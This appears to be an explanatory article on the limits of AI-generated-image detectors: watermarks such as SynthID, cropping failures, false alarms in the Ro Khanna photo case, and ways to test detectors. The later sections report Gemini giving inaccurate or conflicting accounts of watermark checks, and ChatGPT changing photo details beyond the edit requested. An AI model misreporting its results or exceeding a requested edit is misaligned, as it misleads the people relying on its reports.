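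The comparison with camera forensics is also the best argument against relying on such a detector. An examiner who has the camera can take new photographs with it, estimate its noise pattern and compare that pattern with the disputed picture. The examiner knows which trace they are testing and what a match means. A trained detector returns a score that may come from upsampling, missing noise, compression history or a mixture of them, and the user has no reference to compare the score with.

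Even a well-understood trace supports only a narrow conclusion. Nebioglu and colleagues found that restoring the original pixels around an edit also restored the match to the camera. An examiner could correctly conclude that a particular camera took most of the picture, even though a model had generated the important part.

A map of the altered area would give a human reviewer something to inspect. The same researchers trained networks to produce such maps and scored them by intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the area that either covers. EfficientNet averaged 0.49 out of 1 after training on restored backgrounds, so its maps could show a reviewer roughly where to look but often had the wrong outline.

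### Cues that developers add on purpose

Some developers deliberately add a watermark that their own software can recognise. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes its watermark, SynthID, as imperceptible signals embedded in AI-generated content. Tools that check for SynthID or Meta's watermark look for these added signals rather than upsampling artifacts. The developer therefore knows exactly what the cue is and can design it to withstand processing, but users still can't see it.

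A watermark can identify an AI-generated image when both people and ordinary detectors fail to. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes a widely shared picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, in which the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark was still readable after people took screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms.

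Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, compared AI-image detectors with a watermark checker on pictures that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing a woman. ZeroGPT, a popular detector, rated them 93% real, and another detector also rated them real with high confidence. Google's public SynthID site found a watermark from OpenAI's tools. Neither detector's cues are public, so the failure can't be traced to any particular cue.

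Watermarks can also become undetectable when an image is cropped. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* (Vyas and Davis, 2026) describes a Reuters test of 40 pictures from Muse Image, Meta's generator. Meta's tool verified all 40 originals but failed on 55% of them after reporters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 69%. Meta's website had said the tool could identify cropped images. The company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

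Vyas and Davis do not establish why cropping had this effect, but it would be expected if a detector adds up a faint signal over all the pixels. The signal grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Keeping a third of the pixels therefore reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to about 58% of its original value. Cropping makes an upsampling pattern spread across a picture harder to detect for the same reason.

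Errors in the other direction are harder to confirm. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's SynthID detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who had posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The images were apparently real, but the evidence for this came from the people who had posted them, and viewers could not check for the watermark by eye.

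### A correct reading and a wrong conclusion

In November 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of himself watching football with his father. Other users attached a public note, which Marsden quotes in *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool." Khanna replied that he had used AI only to blur family photographs in the background, and posted another version with white boxes over them.

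Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) checked two versions of the photo. OpenAI's tool found a watermark in the blurred version but not in the other, which Hive Moderation also rated unlikely to contain AI-generated content. The tool had correctly detected that OpenAI's software processed the blurred photo, and the mistake was to conclude that the software had generated the scene. Similarly, a detector that relies on decoder traces can misclassify a real photo as AI-generated if the photo has been passed through an autoencoder.

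Novak (2026), in *Don't Be Like Ro Khanna*, explains that a chatbot may watermark an entire image even when the user asks for a minor change. However, besides blurring, the edit distorted two of the background photographs and removed a third.

Novak also describes a reporter who said she had used ChatGPT only to brighten and sharpen a photograph of a woman with designer shoes and a Chanel bag. A journalist at another magazine pointed out that the bag did not match the brand's designs and that the shoes had odd proportions. If ChatGPT caused those discrepancies, it changed details that the picture was supposed to document, even though the reporter had asked for only those two adjustments. Processing by a generator therefore does not prove deception, but it does not show that the content is intact either.

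Khanna could answer the note because he still had an unprocessed original and knew which edit had added the watermark. Someone accused because of an upsampling artifact may have no such original and may not know what caused the artifact. A phone or website may have processed the picture without their knowledge, and an unexplained detector score does not identify the software responsible.

### Misses that nobody notices

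People whose photographs are wrongly flagged can complain, but nobody automatically learns when a detector misses a generated picture. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are generated or edited, can stay high even when a detector misses many of them. The table compares precision with the detection rate for three systems in the study by Nebioglu and colleagues.

| System | Precision, standard edits | Precision, restored backgrounds | Detection rate, standard edits | Detection rate, restored backgrounds |
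|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi's detector | 99.5% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.4% | 88.2% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| Hive Moderation | 99.3% | 94.4% | 83.4% | 10.2% |

These figures come from balanced tests, and precision depends on how common edited pictures are. If they make up a share p of all pictures, and the detector has a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate F, then

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

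Hive's false-alarm rate in this test was about 0.6%. If only 1% of uploads contained edits, its precision would be about 58% for standard edits and 15% for edits with restored backgrounds. A careful reviewer might notice such a large fall, so precision hides the failure less well when edits are rare. But if half of the edits had restored backgrounds, precision would fall only from about 58% to 44%, while the detection rate would fall from 83% to 47%. The number of flags would also fall, but a reviewer could equally take that to mean people were posting fewer edits.

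These misses can happen without anyone trying to evade detection. Nebioglu and colleagues report that several widely used editing programs can keep the original pixels around an edit. On pictures from these programs, Corvi's detector and B-Free scored within one to three points of their results on restored backgrounds. People have an ordinary reason to keep those pixels, because doing so makes the edited picture more faithful to the original photograph.

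### A comparison with medical imaging

Medical classifiers have failed in a related way. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a group of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital was enough to predict it reasonably well.

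Tests on scans from the same hospitals could not show which rule the network had learned, and the same problem affects image detectors. A doctor who received only the network's prediction would not have known that the token mattered, just as a moderator does not know that a score came from missing sensor noise. In both cases, the cue could stop working when the source of the images changed.

Unlike the token on an X-ray, which pneumonia does not cause, an upsampling mark comes from the decoder, so it is sound evidence on at least one useful question, whether an image passed through a decoder. But nobody can check the mark by eye, whereas a doctor who knows to look for the token can see it, and could cover it and run the network again.

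A detector's error can remain undiscovered because a disputed photograph may have no surviving original, whereas doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with another test or by following the patient. Some people who post false pictures also benefit from removing the traces that detectors rely on, a pressure with no close counterpart in ordinary X-ray diagnosis. Good results on old images are therefore a poor guide to how long a detector will keep working.

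### Checks that the evidence supports

The most informative check is to remove the suspected cue, leave the rest of the image unchanged and score the image again. Researchers should also confirm that the removal worked. In the study by Nebioglu and colleagues, the classifier that used only the background's spectrum fell to an AUC of exactly 0.500, or chance, after restoration. Mandelli and colleagues' mask did not always remove the whole pattern. Applying the same removal to untouched photographs would show whether the procedure itself changes the score.

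Adding the cue to a real photograph tests for the opposite error, in which the detector flags a real image as AI-generated. A copy of the photograph made by an autoencoder shows whether the detector flags images that have been processed but contain no invented content. A blurred photograph, like those Pandey used, shows whether it flags a loss of detail.

A user can also set the threshold without any generated images, as Pandey did. The method is to score n real photographs, sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score at position

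k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 photographs and a rate of 5%, k is 950. A new photograph from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. The guarantee applies only to similar photographs, which is why heavier compression raised the false-alarm rate of Pandey's classifiers.

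Tests should cover the whole product, including the part that reports the result. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes a test of Gemini on an image and a video made with Google's AI, and on a real photograph and video that Schenk recorded. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded a real file and a generated one and asked whether each had a watermark. Every time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the second. The fault seemed to be in how the chatbot reported the results, and Google said in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem.

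Conflicting answers about the same image can also reveal a fault. The Intercept (2026) used Gemini three times to check a photograph posted by the White House, which did not dispute that the photograph was doctored. Gemini's first answer was that the picture showed signs of Google's AI, its second was that the picture was authentic, and its third was that Google's AI had not made it. But in Schenk's test, Gemini's repeated answers were consistent and still wrong for half of the files, so repeating a check cannot replace testing with files of known origin.

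A platform can also use such files to look for silent misses. If it regularly adds pictures of known origin to its uploads, including small edits and resized copies, it can measure the detection rate directly. Checking a random sample of unflagged uploads is less efficient. In the Hive example, if 1% of uploads were edited and all of those had restored backgrounds, 1,000 unflagged pictures would contain only about nine missed edits, and a reviewer would still need a reliable way to recognise them.
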